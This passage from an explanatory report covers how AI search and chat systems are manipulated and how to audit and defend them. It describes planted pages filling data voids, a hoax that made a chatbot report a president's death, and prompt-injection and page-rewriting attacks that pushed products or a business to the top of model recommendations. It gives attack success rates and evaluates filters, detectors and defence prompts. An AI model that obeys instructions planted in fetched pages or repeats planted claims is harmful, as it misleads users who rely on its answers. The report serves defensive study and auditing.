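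The two explanations are also compatible. A data void explains how one of the network's pages gets into an answer, but someone may still have been trying to fill the void, and publishing millions of articles on claims that reputable outlets ignore is an efficient way to do so. Alyukov and colleagues do cast doubt on the idea that sheer volume has skewed the chatbots' answers on politics in general.

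Answers to political questions also depend on pages that outsiders can write. Research by Mochizuki and colleagues, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that around 30 per cent of the citations in these answers were to user-generated content. It also found that outsiders could easily modify between 7 and 30 per cent of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

#### A false death report

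In June 2026 DuckDuckGo's chatbot falsely told users that President Donald Trump had died of rabies. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* traces the claim to r/poisonAI, a Reddit community with 45,000 subscribers that tries to get AI models to present false statements as fact. Its members had circulated a joke post claiming that Vice President J.D. Vance had died of the disease. An outlet called WKNA49 News also reported Trump's death as real on 7 June, so the chatbot may have found what looked like confirmation.

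A sitting president gets more coverage than almost anyone, but this coverage offered little protection against false claims. Older pages can't refute a report that the president died this morning, and nobody publishes articles saying that the president doesn't have rabies. The model's prior knowledge doesn't help either, because it would conflict with a true report of the president's death as much as with a false one.

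The lack of other coverage could have exposed the claim as false. If a president had died, thousands of outlets would have reported it within the hour, so finding only a Reddit thread and one little-known outlet is strong evidence against the claim. In the odds formula, that search result has a likelihood ratio far below 1. A system that weighs only the pages it finds will miss this evidence. The same reasoning fails for a minor event, which might well get only two reports even if it happened.

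This was one error by one chatbot, and it doesn't show how often such hoaxes work. But Guerra and colleagues also found that, of the voids they studied, those involving false details about real and recent events were the easiest to fill. Google says it aims to show no overviews for hard news, which would address this weakness. That doesn't help users of other companies' products, and Google's software has to recognise a question as news before any major outlet has covered the event.

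### Why "best" is easy to influence

A model can check a false drug dose against the correct one, but there is no correct answer to which laptop is best. Buyers differ in whether they care most about battery life or price, and two honest reviewers can rank the same laptops in opposite orders. A page that ranks a mediocre laptop first therefore contradicts no settled fact. Sellers also have a direct financial interest in the answer. In Liu and colleagues' citation map, answers to requests for recommendations drew on the most concentrated set of websites, so sellers know roughly where to publish.

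The wording of a question affects how easily a planted name fits into the answer. When the agents in Zhang and colleagues' simulation fetched altered text about brunch, their reports named the invented restaurant in 89, 70 and 30 per cent of cases, depending on the agent. For questions that compared two named products, such as a Roomba and a Dyson vacuum cleaner, the rates were 14 and 18 per cent for the two agents that fetched the text. Such questions have no obvious place for a third product. Each rate comes from a small number of runs.

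#### Early attacks and the sellers' dilemma

Researchers first showed in 2024 that sellers could use prompt injection to promote their products in AI search engines. In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer and colleagues inserted instructions into the pages of real products. A program generated many variants of these instructions, then kept and refined those that raised a product's position in the model's answer. This moved low-ranked products towards the top.

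*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) demonstrates attacks on commercial systems, including the AI search features of Bing and Perplexity. In a "preference manipulation attack", a seller tries to make the model prefer its page or product to a competitor's. Developers have since trained models to reject many injected instructions, so the success rates from that time are out of date, but the paper's argument about incentives still holds.

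Suppose two camera makers share 100 sales. Each cell in this table of invented numbers gives the first maker's sales and then the second's.

| | Second maker is honest | Second maker manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| First maker is honest | 50, 50 | 30, 70 |
| First maker manipulates | 70, 30 | 45, 45 |

If the second camera maker is honest, the first sells 70 cameras by manipulating and 50 by staying honest. If the second manipulates, the first sells 45 by doing the same and 30 by staying honest. Each maker therefore sells more by manipulating, whatever the other does. Yet when both manipulate, each sells 45 cameras instead of the 50 it would sell if both were honest, because some buyers get bad advice and stop trusting the recommendations. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company that stays honest while its competitor manipulates loses sales, so one dishonest seller can push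 a whole market into manipulation.

*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark, C-SEO Bench, which found that the gains from optimising a page may not last when several providers optimise at once. Sellers might still keep optimising, since one who stops while the others continue could fall behind.

#### Moving a real business to first place

Caville and colleagues tested how easily a real business can reach the top of an AI model's recommendations. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for ranked lists, saved the pages the models had found, and then changed one page that already mentioned the business they wanted to promote. They kept the other pages and their order the same, so any change in the ranking came from the edited page or from random variation between runs.

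A second language model proposed the changes, and a third read Claude's new answer and reported the business's position in it. The second model used this feedback to revise its changes up to 20 times, always starting from the original page. The researchers had defined 23 techniques and allowed only one in each trial.

The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. The researchers retested the successful pages in fresh sessions, where the business came first 80.5 per cent of the time on average. If the failed trials count as zero, the average across all trials was about 40 per cent. Plain claims about rankings, and lists with the business already in place, generally worked better than instructions to the model, though the size of the difference varied between the two models.

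Claude looked much safer in SearchGEO, where Haiku 4.5 recommended the invented product only occasionally and Sonnet 4.6, the predecessor of Sonnet 5, never did. Claude probably did worse in SIREN partly because the attacks promoted real businesses that honest pages may also mention, which gave it less reason for suspicion. Another likely reason is that the attacker could see the result and try again, as a seller can with any public AI search engine. A system that refuses to recommend invented products may still be easy to persuade that a real hotel is the best one in town.

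The 124 trials covered only eight combinations of question and model, and both models came from one company. As in SearchGEO, the model always received the changed page, so a seller's overall chance of success would be lower than in the trials.

### The subjects side by side

The table compares the subjects by the features that seem to matter most for manipulation. "M" marks an entry that rests on a measurement, "S" a rule or aim that Google has stated, and "I" an inference. Most entries are inferences, because no study has measured all these features on one set of questions. Common and obscure health questions have separate rows because the evidence suggests they differ more from each other than health does from finance.

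| Subject | Independent material | Model's prior knowledge | Can a reader check the answer? | Commercial motive | Special rules at Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common health questions | Plentiful, though some of it is wrong (M) | Strong (I) | Usually, against official guidance (I) | High for treatments and supplements (I) | YMYL (S), but overviews appeared on 96.4% of questions (M) |
| New or obscure health terms | Scarce (I) | Weak or none (I) | Hard without medical training (I) | High for unproven compounds (I) | YMYL (S), with little to rank highly (I) |
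| Finance | Plentiful (I) | Strong on general advice, none on today's prices (I) | Fees yes, forecasts no (I) | Very high (I) | YMYL (S) |
| Law | Plentiful, but divided by country and state (I) | Strong on main rules, weak on local services (I) | Statutes yes, quality of a service hardly (I) | High for services (I) | YMYL where a wrong answer could do serious harm (I) |
| Established political facts | Plentiful (I) | Strong (I) | Usually (I) | Low, but the political motive is high (I) | YMYL where the welfare of society is at stake (S) |
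| Breaking news | Scarce at first (I) | Very weak: GPT-4o answered 8.8% of recent news questions from memory (M) | Often only later (I) | Some, from advertising (I) | Aim of no overviews for hard news, as of 2024 (S) |
| "Best" product or service | Plentiful, but sellers pay for part of it (M) | Good on known brands, none on new ones (I) | No agreed answer (I) | Very high: vendors sell placement in AI answers (M) | General spam policy (S) |

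## Estimating how exposed a single question is

A comparison of whole subjects is too coarse for someone who has to answer for one question. Most health questions may be fairly safe while a question about one new supplement is wide open. An assessor can estimate the exposure of a single question on a single system by multiplying four chances:

exposure = chance that the system searches × chance that it fetches a planted page, if it searches × chance that it adopts the page's claim, if it fetches the page × chance that the answer carries no warning, if it adopts the claim

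This adds a step at each end of the two-part product that the Cornell Tech researchers used for research agents. Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose a system searches in all of 100 runs, fetches the planted page in 20 and adopts its claim in 10. The adoption rate is 10 out of 20, or 50 per cent, and multiplying it by the 20 per cent retrieval rate gives the correct 10 per cent. Using 10 out of 100 as the adoption rate would count retrieval twice and give 2 per cent.

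The estimate also assumes that somebody has planted a page. The likelihood of that depends largely on who would profit, and none of these experiments measures it.

Whether a model searches at all can decide the result. Chen and colleagues ran some of the models tested on the SearchGEO questions inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Without an instruction to search, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 29 per cent of cases and MiniMax M2.7 in 0.3 per cent. With the instruction, both searched at least 99 per cent of the time, and MiniMax recommended the invented product in 13.6 per cent of attacked cases. If that rate also held for its rare unprompted searches, its exposure without the instruction would be about 0.04 per cent (0.3 per cent × 13.6 per cent), and it would look almost immune only because it hardly ever searched.

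### The chain in the Fudan counts

The first live test by Liu and colleagues at Fudan University produced 1,004 answers in a week. Of these, 375 (37.4 per cent) were given on or after the day the answering system first cited a planted article on the same topic. Of those 375, 176 (46.9 per cent) cited a planted article.

375/1,004 × 176/375 = 176/1,004 = 17.5%

The 375 cancels out, so the product equals the rate for the full week. Splitting the rate is still useful because it shows that nearly two-thirds of the answers came from systems that had not started citing the articles.

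The first factor roughly combines searching and finding the page, and the second is the chance that the system then cites it. These factors don't match the chain exactly because the researchers could not see which pages the systems fetched. A system that read an article every day without citing it would count as never having found it. The second factor is also somewhat too high, since the count for each system starts on a day when it cited at least one article. An operator can avoid both problems by using its own retrieval logs.

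Liu and colleagues did not score warnings, but the data-void experiment by Guerra and colleagues gives an example of the last factor, the chance that an affected answer carries no warning. Of their 504 answers, 149 (29.6 per cent) cited or used a planted page, and 109 of those (73.2 per cent) did so without any warning, which is 21.6 per cent of all answers. Among the answers that cited or used a planted page, Gemini gave a warning in 10 of 56, ChatGPT in 15 of 45 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in 15 of 48.

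The links are not independent of the question, so multiplying the Fudan rate of 17.5 per cent by 73.2 per cent would give a figure (12.8 per cent) that describes neither study. False details about breaking news were the easiest to get into answers, but the answers that contained them were also more likely than average to include a warning (odds ratio 2.06). Reused outdated terms got in about as often as the average void, and warnings were less likely (odds ratio 0.37). An assessor therefore has to measure all four links on the same question and system, or at least say which measurements come from elsewhere.

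### One experiment, several headlines

The Fudan test can support very different headlines, all of them accurate.

| What is counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that cited the invented concept at least once | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Answers about the concept that cited an article, from first citation onwards | 129 of 205 | 62.9% |
| Answers on all three topics that cited an article, from first citation onwards | 176 of 375 | 46.9% |
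| All answers that cited an article | 176 of 1,004 | 17.5% |
| All answers that contained a marker | 75 of 1,004 | 7.5% |

The top row shows whether the trick can work anywhere, which is what an attacker wants to know. A user who wants to know the chance of getting an affected answer needs one of the last two rows. "Up to" figures are the least informative, since they come from the most favourable combination of system and topic. In this experiment that was Doubao and the invented concept, where 65.7 per cent of answers contained a marker after the first citation.

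Leaving out failures also raises the estimate. Guerra and colleagues report a success rate of 31 per cent, which rises to 42.3 per cent when low-visibility pages are excluded. The higher figure is a fair estimate for attackers who make sure their pages are indexed, but too high for others.

### Auditing one question

Users will phrase a question in many ways, so the assessor starts the audit by writing perhaps ten paraphrases, before seeing any results. Liu and colleagues ordered theirs from a general request for information to a decision such as whether to buy. Guerra and colleagues kept theirs short, because someone who has just heard a rumour is unlikely to repeat all of it. If the question is about a product, only some of the paraphrases should name it.

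The assessor next records a clean baseline by running every paraphrase several times with no planted page and saving the answers, the searches and the pages fetched. Without this baseline, ordinary errors look like manipulation. In SearchGEO, 38 of the 572 clean answers scored at least halfway towards the attacker's claim, mostly on health questions, where the reference answers were more cautious than current clinical guidelines. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted each model's clean score from its score under attack.

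The assessor then puts test pages into a private copy of the system instead of publishing them, as SearchGEO's software did by replacing search results. An operator can go further and add the pages to a private copy of the search index, which also tests whether the ranking software would retrieve them. Two details affect the result:

- An invented name must not belong to anything real. The SearchGEO team found that names in 14 of its 44 tasks matched existing products, and replaced them.
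- The genuine pages should be complete. About 30 per cent of the real results in SearchGEO were only snippets, because of paywalls and blocks on automated reading, so the planted pages may have faced weaker competition than they would on the web.

Outsiders can't alter a commercial product's searches, but they can record the baseline, map the cited pages, and test the same model with their own search software. That test measures the model's adoption rate, though the finished product may behave differently.

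The assessor then needs to repeat each condition, because a single run could easily put a question in the wrong category. Guerra and colleagues put their questions to three systems every day and checked whether the outcome for each void stayed the same. Between the last two runs, it changed for 14 to 18 per cent of the voids, depending on the system. Over the last five days, it changed at least once for 23 to 34 per cent. The assessor should also log failed runs, because missing answers can distort a comparison if they are more common on one system than another. The Fudan schedule implies 1,050 answers, but the researchers analysed 1,004.

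Citation, adoption and shift need separate scores. A system can link to a page and ignore its claims, repeat the claims without a link, or shift towards them without mentioning the product. A count of links would have missed two answers in the Fudan test that contained a marker although the system had not yet cited any article on that topic.

Evaluators need to decide in advance how to count borderline answers. Liu and colleagues had two people review possible paraphrases of a marker, and counted unresolved cases as no marker. That is cautious for researchers who want to show that an attack works, but a defender who wants to show that a system is safe should count unresolved cases as adoptions.

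Finally, a judge from another model family should rescore a sample of the answers, and people should check the disagreements. Guerra and colleagues compared four language models as judges on 38 answers that had no link to the planted page. The researchers had found by hand that three of these answers used the page's content. The best judge found all three but raised two false alarms, while Claude and Sonar Pro each missed one and raised three false alarms. False alarms can outnumber real cases when few answers use the planted content, so the researchers checked every positive verdict themselves.

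### How much a small sample can show

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the invented product in SearchGEO's 264 attacked cases. By the 3/n rule, the true rate at which it would do so could be as high as 3/264, or about 1.1 per cent. But the 264 cases come from 44 questions, each tested under six kinds of attack. Attacks on the same question share the same genuine pages and prior knowledge, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If only the questions are independent, the limit is 3/44, or nearly 7 per cent.

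Survey statisticians have a formula for cases in between:

effective sample size = number of answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of answers per question, and ρ (rho) measures how alike answers to the same question are. The effective sample is all 264 answers if ρ is 0, and 264/6 = 44 if ρ is 1. Guerra and colleagues estimated a similar quantity at 0.366 for their data voids. With that value, the effective sample is about 93 and the upper limit is about 3 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because their figure comes from different questions and from a statistical model that measures similarity on another scale.

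The right unit also depends on what the assessor wants to know. The number of questions matters most for predicting how a model will handle a new question. In an audit of one question, the number of wordings matters most, so 200 answers to 100 paraphrases are better evidence of how the model will respond to users' other wordings than 200 answers to ten paraphrases.

For results other than zero, Liu and colleagues use the Wilson interval. It contains every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, meaning that the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. If p is the observed rate, n the number of answers and z = 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval, its limits are

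[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Yuanbao, an assistant from the Chinese company Tencent, cited a planted article in all five of its answers about the invented concept after its first citation. With p = 1 and n = 5, the formula gives

(1 + 0.384 ± 1.96 × √0.0384) / 1.768 = (1.384 ± 0.384) / 1.768

The limits are 0.566 and 1, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 57 to 100 per cent. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), would put both limits at 100 per cent, wrongly implying that five answers leave no uncertainty. Even the Wilson interval is too narrow here. The researchers asked five questions a day, so all five answers probably came from a single day, and the count started on that day because the system had cited an article.

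The interval shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Kimi, another Chinese assistant, reproduced a marker in 10 of 20 answers about the concept, which gives an interval of 30 to 70 per cent. To measure a rate near 50 per cent to within 5 percentage points, an assessor needs about 380 independent answers.

### Two invented audits

All the numbers in this example are invented. In one audit, the question is how many moons Mars has, and the test page gives a wrong number. In the other, the question is whether Ulvexa, the made-up supplement from the data-void study, is safe for children, and the test page promotes the supplement.

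| Link in the chain (invented numbers) | Moons of Mars | Ulvexa |
|---|---|---|
| The system searches | 40% | 95% |
| It fetches the test page, if it searches | 2% | 60% |
| It adopts the claim, if it fetches the page | 5% | 50% |
| It gives no warning, if it adopts the claim | 50% | 75% |
| Exposure | 0.02% | 21.4% |

Ulvexa is estimated to be about a thousand times as exposed. Retrieval accounts for a factor of 30, adoption for a factor of 10, and searching and warnings together for a factor of less than 4. An assessor who measured only adoption would report that it was ten times as exposed.

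Measuring the rates in the chain separately also makes it possible to estimate a very small exposure. At a true rate of 0.02 per cent, 200 ordinary runs would almost certainly show no successes, and the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 1.5 per cent. If the assessor puts the test page directly into the search results, they can measure adoption without waiting for a rare retrieval. If the invented 5 per cent adoption rate came from 5 adoptions in 100 such runs, its Wilson interval would be 2.2 to 11.2 per cent. The exposure would then lie between about 0.01 and 0.04 per cent if the other three rates were exactly right, though in practice they would be uncertain too.

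A question with low exposure can still mislead many people if enough of them ask it. If ten million people ask about Mars and a thousand ask about the supplement Ulvexa, the invented rates imply about 2,000 wrong answers on Mars and 214 on Ulvexa. A wrong answer about a child's medicine could do far more harm than one about Mars, so the assessor has to consider the consequences separately.

### How audits go wrong

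Memory from earlier tests can carry a planted claim into later ones. OpenClaw normally keeps one continuing session. Chen and colleagues found that a full run of 308 cases would have left more than a thousand earlier questions and answers in the same context, so they gave each case a fresh session. Guerra and colleagues turned off both saved memories and chat history in ChatGPT.

The software around a model can also make an attack appear to have failed. OpenClaw's standard instructions tell the assistant to stay silent in some group chats, and DeepSeek V4 Flash stayed silent on 60 per cent of the research questions until the researchers clarified the instruction. An empty answer contains no recommendation, so automatic scoring would have counted it as resistance to the attack.

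Search indexes change during an audit. In the Fudan test, Doubao cited an article about the invented concept on the first day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took it up more gradually, over the third to fifth days. In the data-void study, Google indexed the more visible pages within 48 hours, but the researchers saw the AI companies' crawlers reach the older site only after ten days. An auditor who stops after a week could conclude that a model resists manipulation when the pages simply haven't been indexed yet. If the clean runs are done one month and the attacked runs the next, new genuine pages can also change the answer. Alternating clean and attacked runs on the same days avoids this.

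The SearchGEO models scored their own answers leniently, which suggests that a judge can miss the same errors as the model it scores. The risk is greater if the judge also wrote the test pages. A second judge helps only if the sample contains enough successes and failures to show where the two judges' scores differ.

An audit can test a different product from the one people use. Guerra and colleagues used programming interfaces for Gemini and Perplexity after checking that the results matched the consumer versions. ChatGPT's results did not match, so they used its website instead. They tested GPT-5.2, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, and their rates may not hold for its successors. Audit records should include the exact model identifier, the date and how the model was accessed, because a company can release a new model under the same name.

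### Planting pages on the live web

Only a live test measures every stage of a commercial system, including the index and spam filters that a private copy may lack. But it also puts falsehoods where strangers can find them. The invented disease bixonimania ended up in a peer-reviewed paper. The Cornell Tech and SearchGEO researchers avoided this risk by testing privately.

The two teams that did publish took precautions. Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, politics, public safety and content aimed at vulnerable people. They did not impersonate anyone. They deleted their posts within four weeks of each phase, then asked all ten systems about the topics again to check for remaining traces. They reported their findings to the ten companies and received acknowledgements for six of the systems. Guerra and colleagues included health and politics, but used only claims they judged harmless.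 They attached false news to events such as trade fairs, except for the nonsensical claim about the Epstein files. They discarded a claim that an invented aircraft outperformed its rivals, because it could have surfaced in searches about real aircraft. They also switched off the setting that lets OpenAI train on a user's chats, and took the pages down after the study.

These precautions reduce the risk but do not remove it. Deleted articles from the Fudan test kept appearing in answers for days. The team also bought 13 posts from a GEO vendor on accounts it did not control, so it could only ask for their deletion and record which ones stayed up.

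Restricting live tests to harmless topics also limits what they can show. Nobody has responsibly measured how often a false cancer treatment planted on the open web would reach an AI search engine's answers, and the rates for scented boxes and red aircraft are a poor substitute. For high-stakes questions, an operator's private test is safer and more informative. An outsider who wants to test such a question should ask the operator for access before considering a live page.

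## Choosing defences and checking that they work

An audit shows whether the weak point for a given question is the search step, the model's handling of a page or the lack of a warning, so the operator can choose defences to match. Few defences work against both injected instructions and false evidence. A system that rejects more planted pages will usually also reject more honest ones.

### Keeping planted pages out of the results

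Google's spam policies also cover its AI answers. According to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to get a brand into those answers.

In October Google updated its guidance on preventing user-generated spam to name tools that let users publish shared pages, generated content or web apps (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*). Montti (2026), in *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*, reads the change as a sign of where Google's manual actions, the penalties its staff impose on sites, are heading. Pressure on sites that host other people's content makes sense because they can delete planted posts, which AI companies usually can't do.

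Enforcement is much harder when the planted text is one comment on a respected forum, as Southern (2026) notes in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, drawing on the Cornell Tech study of research agents. Volunteer moderators can help, as Reddit's supplement community did when it changed its practices, but they also miss things. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech recall an editor on Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went undetected for more than a decade.

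An operator can also block sites that anyone can write on, which removes any text planted there. The Cornell Tech researchers blocked eight such sites in Co-STORM, one of their open-source research agents, and ran all 176 of their questions again. The agent didn't search more to compensate, so the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. A language model's rating of the reports barely changed, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. However, the researchers warn that such ratings mostly measure how well the model writes and may not reflect the loss of first-hand experience. A block list also misses open sites that nobody has added to it.

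#### A filter for pages that carry instructions

Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, score each search result before it enters the context:

risk = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

Here *r* is the page's relevance to the question, *a* measures signs of search manipulation (such as repeated search terms or copied text), and *i* is the likelihood that the page contains an instruction. Training sets *b* and the *β* weights, and *σ* converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The last two terms let the weight of the warning signs vary with the page's relevance. The software withholds any page that scores above about 0.974 and moves the next result up.

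The researchers tested the filter on a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts, using 300 questions and four ways of building a malicious page. Without the filter, the malicious page was among the ten results passed to the model in 85 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the search method. The filter reduced this to 14 to 16 per cent, a relative reduction of about 83 per cent. It wrongly withheld 0.59 to 0.65 per cent of clean results, slightly above the 0.5 per cent target. It hardly affected the quality of the ranking.

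A filter that looked only for instructions did much worse, letting the page through in 42 per cent of cases. One that looked only for search manipulation let it through in 14 per cent, but made the ranking of clean results noticeably worse. These versions used different thresholds, so the comparison is rough.

The study shows that the filter lets fewer malicious pages reach the model, but not that fewer answers are manipulated. In a follow-up with 104 cases, the researchers could not confirm that either of two small models had followed an injected instruction even without the filter, so they could not measure whether the filter reduced manipulation. They also knew all four ways of building the page when they developed the filter. They did not test false evidence, and a page like Germain's, with no instruction and no stuffed keywords, would probably score low.

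#### A filter for false evidence

TRIS, the work of Bin Munir and colleagues, does target false evidence. It has three layers:

- The first layer converts the retrieved texts into embeddings with a different model from the one used for the search, sorts them into three groups by similarity and keeps the largest group.
- The second compares the question with the opening words of each text and discards close matches, because the texts in the PoisonedRAG attack begin by repeating the question.
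- The third has a language model answer the question from memory and then discards texts that strongly contradict that answer. It is slow, so by default it runs only when the other two disagree.

The table shows the results for the attack that TRIS's developers had repeated with 50 retrieved texts, up to five of them planted.

| Questions | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TRIS | Right answers, no attack | Right answers under attack, TRIS |
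|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 67% | 3% | 76% | 74% |
| Multi-step questions | 87% | 14% | 74% | 58% |
| MS MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 76% |

Most of the protection comes from the second layer, which on its own reduced the success rate on the Google searches from 67 to 4 per cent and took about 8 milliseconds per question. That is a strong result against this attack, but it gives little reason to expect similar protection on the web, where a planted page doesn't have to repeat the question. Legitimate question-and-answer pages often do repeat it, so the layer might discard some of them.

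The first layer depends on how many texts are retrieved and how many of them are planted. With five retrieved texts, the grouping became unreliable and the attack succeeded 85 to 93 per cent of the time despite the filter. When Bin Munir and colleagues planted up to 20 texts per question, the success rate did not rise above 4 per cent, but 20 is still a minority of the 50 texts retrieved. If most of the relevant pages are planted, a rule that keeps the largest group may keep those and drop the genuine ones.

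The third layer cannot check a page when the model has no knowledge to compare with it. In a test with ten questions about events after the model's training, the layer made no judgements and let every text through. This is a sensible way to fail because it discards no legitimate news, but it means that only the other two layers can protect questions about new products and new terms.

#### Screening by fluency or by another model

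Filters designed for older attacks look for garbled text, to which a language model assigns low probability. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 forum snippets containing planted text with 300 clean ones and found that the planted snippets were slightly more fluent. Such a filter would have removed clean snippets and kept the planted ones.

A language model can instead judge each snippet for signs of manipulation. The researchers estimate that screening only user-generated pages would increase an agent's model calls by 7 to 11 per cent, and screening every page would increase them by 33 to 61 per cent. They did not measure how many planted comments such a check would catch. It would also have to distinguish planted recommendations from genuine ones by satisfied customers.

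### Keeping instructions separate from fetched text

Once a page is in the context, the operator can try to stop the model from obeying instructions in it. The simplest method is to mark the page as data, for example with a prompt that calls the retrieved text untrusted. In the SearchInject follow-up, such a prompt had little effect on accuracy on clean questions. One model answered 34 of 90 correctly with the prompt and 36 without it, and the other answered 47 either way. Neither model followed instructions in the retrieved text, with or without the prompt, so the test could not show a benefit.

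Training models to rank instructions by their source, a method known as the instruction hierarchy, can make the marking more reliable. Two research methods, StruQ and SecAlign, address the boundary between instructions and data more directly. StruQ puts the two in separate parts of the prompt and trains the model to follow only the instruction part. SecAlign trains the model to prefer responses that answer the user over ones that obey the injection. The low rates of successful injection that Anthropic and OpenAI now report suggest that this general kind of training works.

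#### Perplexity's detectors

A separate detector can check the page before the main model reads it. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for such detectors that Perplexity and university researchers released in October 2026. The test extends Perplexity's earlier BrowseSafe and contains 38,675 pairs of pages that are identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. Most of the injections come from real websites that a browser agent had visited since September 2025.

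The pairs are also useful for training. If the malicious pages in a training set were mostly forums and the clean ones mostly news sites, a detector could score well by recognising forums. The researchers therefore added a penalty that compares the two versions of the same page:

penalty = λ × log(1 + exp(m − (score of the injected page − score of the clean page)))

The penalty is large unless the injected version scores at least about m higher than the clean one, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to ordinary accuracy. The resulting detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, has 0.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

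The table compares it with general models that the researchers simply asked to classify each page. F1 combines the share of injections caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 100. Markdown is plain text with simple formatting marks.

| Detector | F1, page code | False alarms, page code | False alarms, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3 | 1.4% | 7.4% |
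| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6 | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3 | 21.0% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5 | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9 | 66.9% | 68.7% |

BrowseSafe-Guard has an advantage here because it was trained on pages from the same collection. Still, a small specialised detector can evidently do this job without a frontier model's general ability.

The false alarms matter more than they might seem to. If a search returns ten clean pages and the detector errs independently on each, the chance that it discards at least one is

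1 − (1 − false-alarm rate)^10

BrowseSafe-Guard's false-alarm rate is about 13 per cent with page code and 54 per cent with Markdown. The clean pages in the benchmark contain buttons, menus and help text that resemble instructions, so the rate on ordinary search results could be lower. Losing one page in ten rarely ruins an answer about a well-covered subject such as Mars, but on an obscure subject that page might be the only reliable one.

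Answers also need to be tested, even when detection works, because some models in the study correctly identified an injection when asked to classify the page, then followed it when given a task. Published detectors are also less effective against attackers who revise their text after each failure, so results from fixed attacks somewhat overstate how well detectors work.

Like David C, *Building Browser Agents* (2025) predicts that such defences will only reduce the risk, and adds that even a minimal failure rate is unacceptable for an agent that can access email or a bank account.

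#### Why these defences leave false evidence alone

All of these methods look for instructions, and a forged study contains none. Even a model that follows the instruction hierarchy perfectly should take information from the study. An operator who has dealt with prompt injection therefore still needs a way to check the page against other evidence.

### Answering from each page separately

One way to make that comparison is to stop a persuasive page from influencing how the model reads the others. RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model answer from each page separately, then combines the keywords that enough of those answers share. It has a mathematical guarantee that holds if no more than a set number of pages are planted.

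A simple vote shows the strength and limit of the idea. Suppose each page gets one vote and the three planted pages all support the same false claim.

| Pages found | One vote per page | One vote per independent source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 genuine and agreeing, 3 planted | Genuine claim wins 7 to 3 | Genuine claim wins 7 to 1 |
| 1 genuine, 3 planted | False claim wins 3 to 1 | Tie, 1 to 1 |
| 0 genuine, 3 planted | False claim wins 3 to 0 | False claim wins 1 to 0 |
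| 7 genuine, each naming a different product, 3 planted | Planted product wins with 3 votes | Eight products tie with 1 vote each |

The vote works when ten pages cover a well-documented fact. In a data void, most of the pages are planted, so the same vote picks the planted answer. RobustRAG's guarantee doesn't help here, because it holds only when few pages are planted. The last row shows that a simple vote can also fail on a subject that many pages cover. If seven honest reviewers each prefer a different laptop, three coordinated pages that recommend the same one can win the vote.

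Counting independent sources instead of pages removes the benefit of publishing more pages, but it can't make up for missing evidence. In the first data void the result is a tie, and in the second the planted claim still wins. The system therefore also needs a minimum, such as two independent sources, and should say it can't confirm any claim that falls short. Honest claims from a single source would then go unconfirmed too, including most of what a new company says about itself.

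It is hard to establish that two sources are independent. An operator can search its own index for coordinated posting like the posting that exposed the Chinese promotion network. Software can also trace citations back and count everything that rests on one study as a single source, or check whether the institution behind the study exists. Chen and colleagues, who built SearchGEO, recommend provenance tracking, independence checks and verification of citation chains for this reason, but they did not test them.

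#### RobustRAG and its successors

Bin Munir and colleagues reran RobustRAG alongside TRIS, using simplified keyword extraction. When RobustRAG's threshold was well chosen, the attack succeeded in 6.7 per cent of cases on the Google searches and 3.3 per cent on the multi-step questions, but the system answered only 36.7 and 66.7 per cent of the questions correctly, respectively. Each set had 30 questions, so one question changes these figures by more than 3 points.

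Reading pages separately also takes more computation. RobustRAG made 31 to 36 model calls per question, while TRIS in its default form needed one. TrustRAG, a successor that ranks pages by a trust score, did about as well as TRIS on two of the three question sets but let through 20 per cent of attacks on MS MARCO, compared with 4 per cent for TRIS. In a smaller test with TrustRAG's optional language-model check switched on, the results were too close to show which was better. Bin Munir and colleagues suggest using TRIS to filter the pages and RobustRAG to combine the answers, but nobody seems to have tried this yet.

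### Telling the model to be suspicious

A prompt is the easiest defence to add, since it needs no new software. Chen and colleagues wrote one based on guidance from OWASP, a software security non-profit. They instructed the model to rank sources in five tiers, check that web domains were authentic, require two or three independent sources for a claim, and treat all fetched text as potentially hostile. They tested the prompt on three of the models that had done badly in SearchGEO.

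They also ran the same models inside OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, with its standard instructions and tools. OpenClaw wasn't designed to defend against planted pages, so this part of the test shows how ordinary software around a model affects its resistance to them.

| Model | No defence | Defence prompt | Inside OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
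| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

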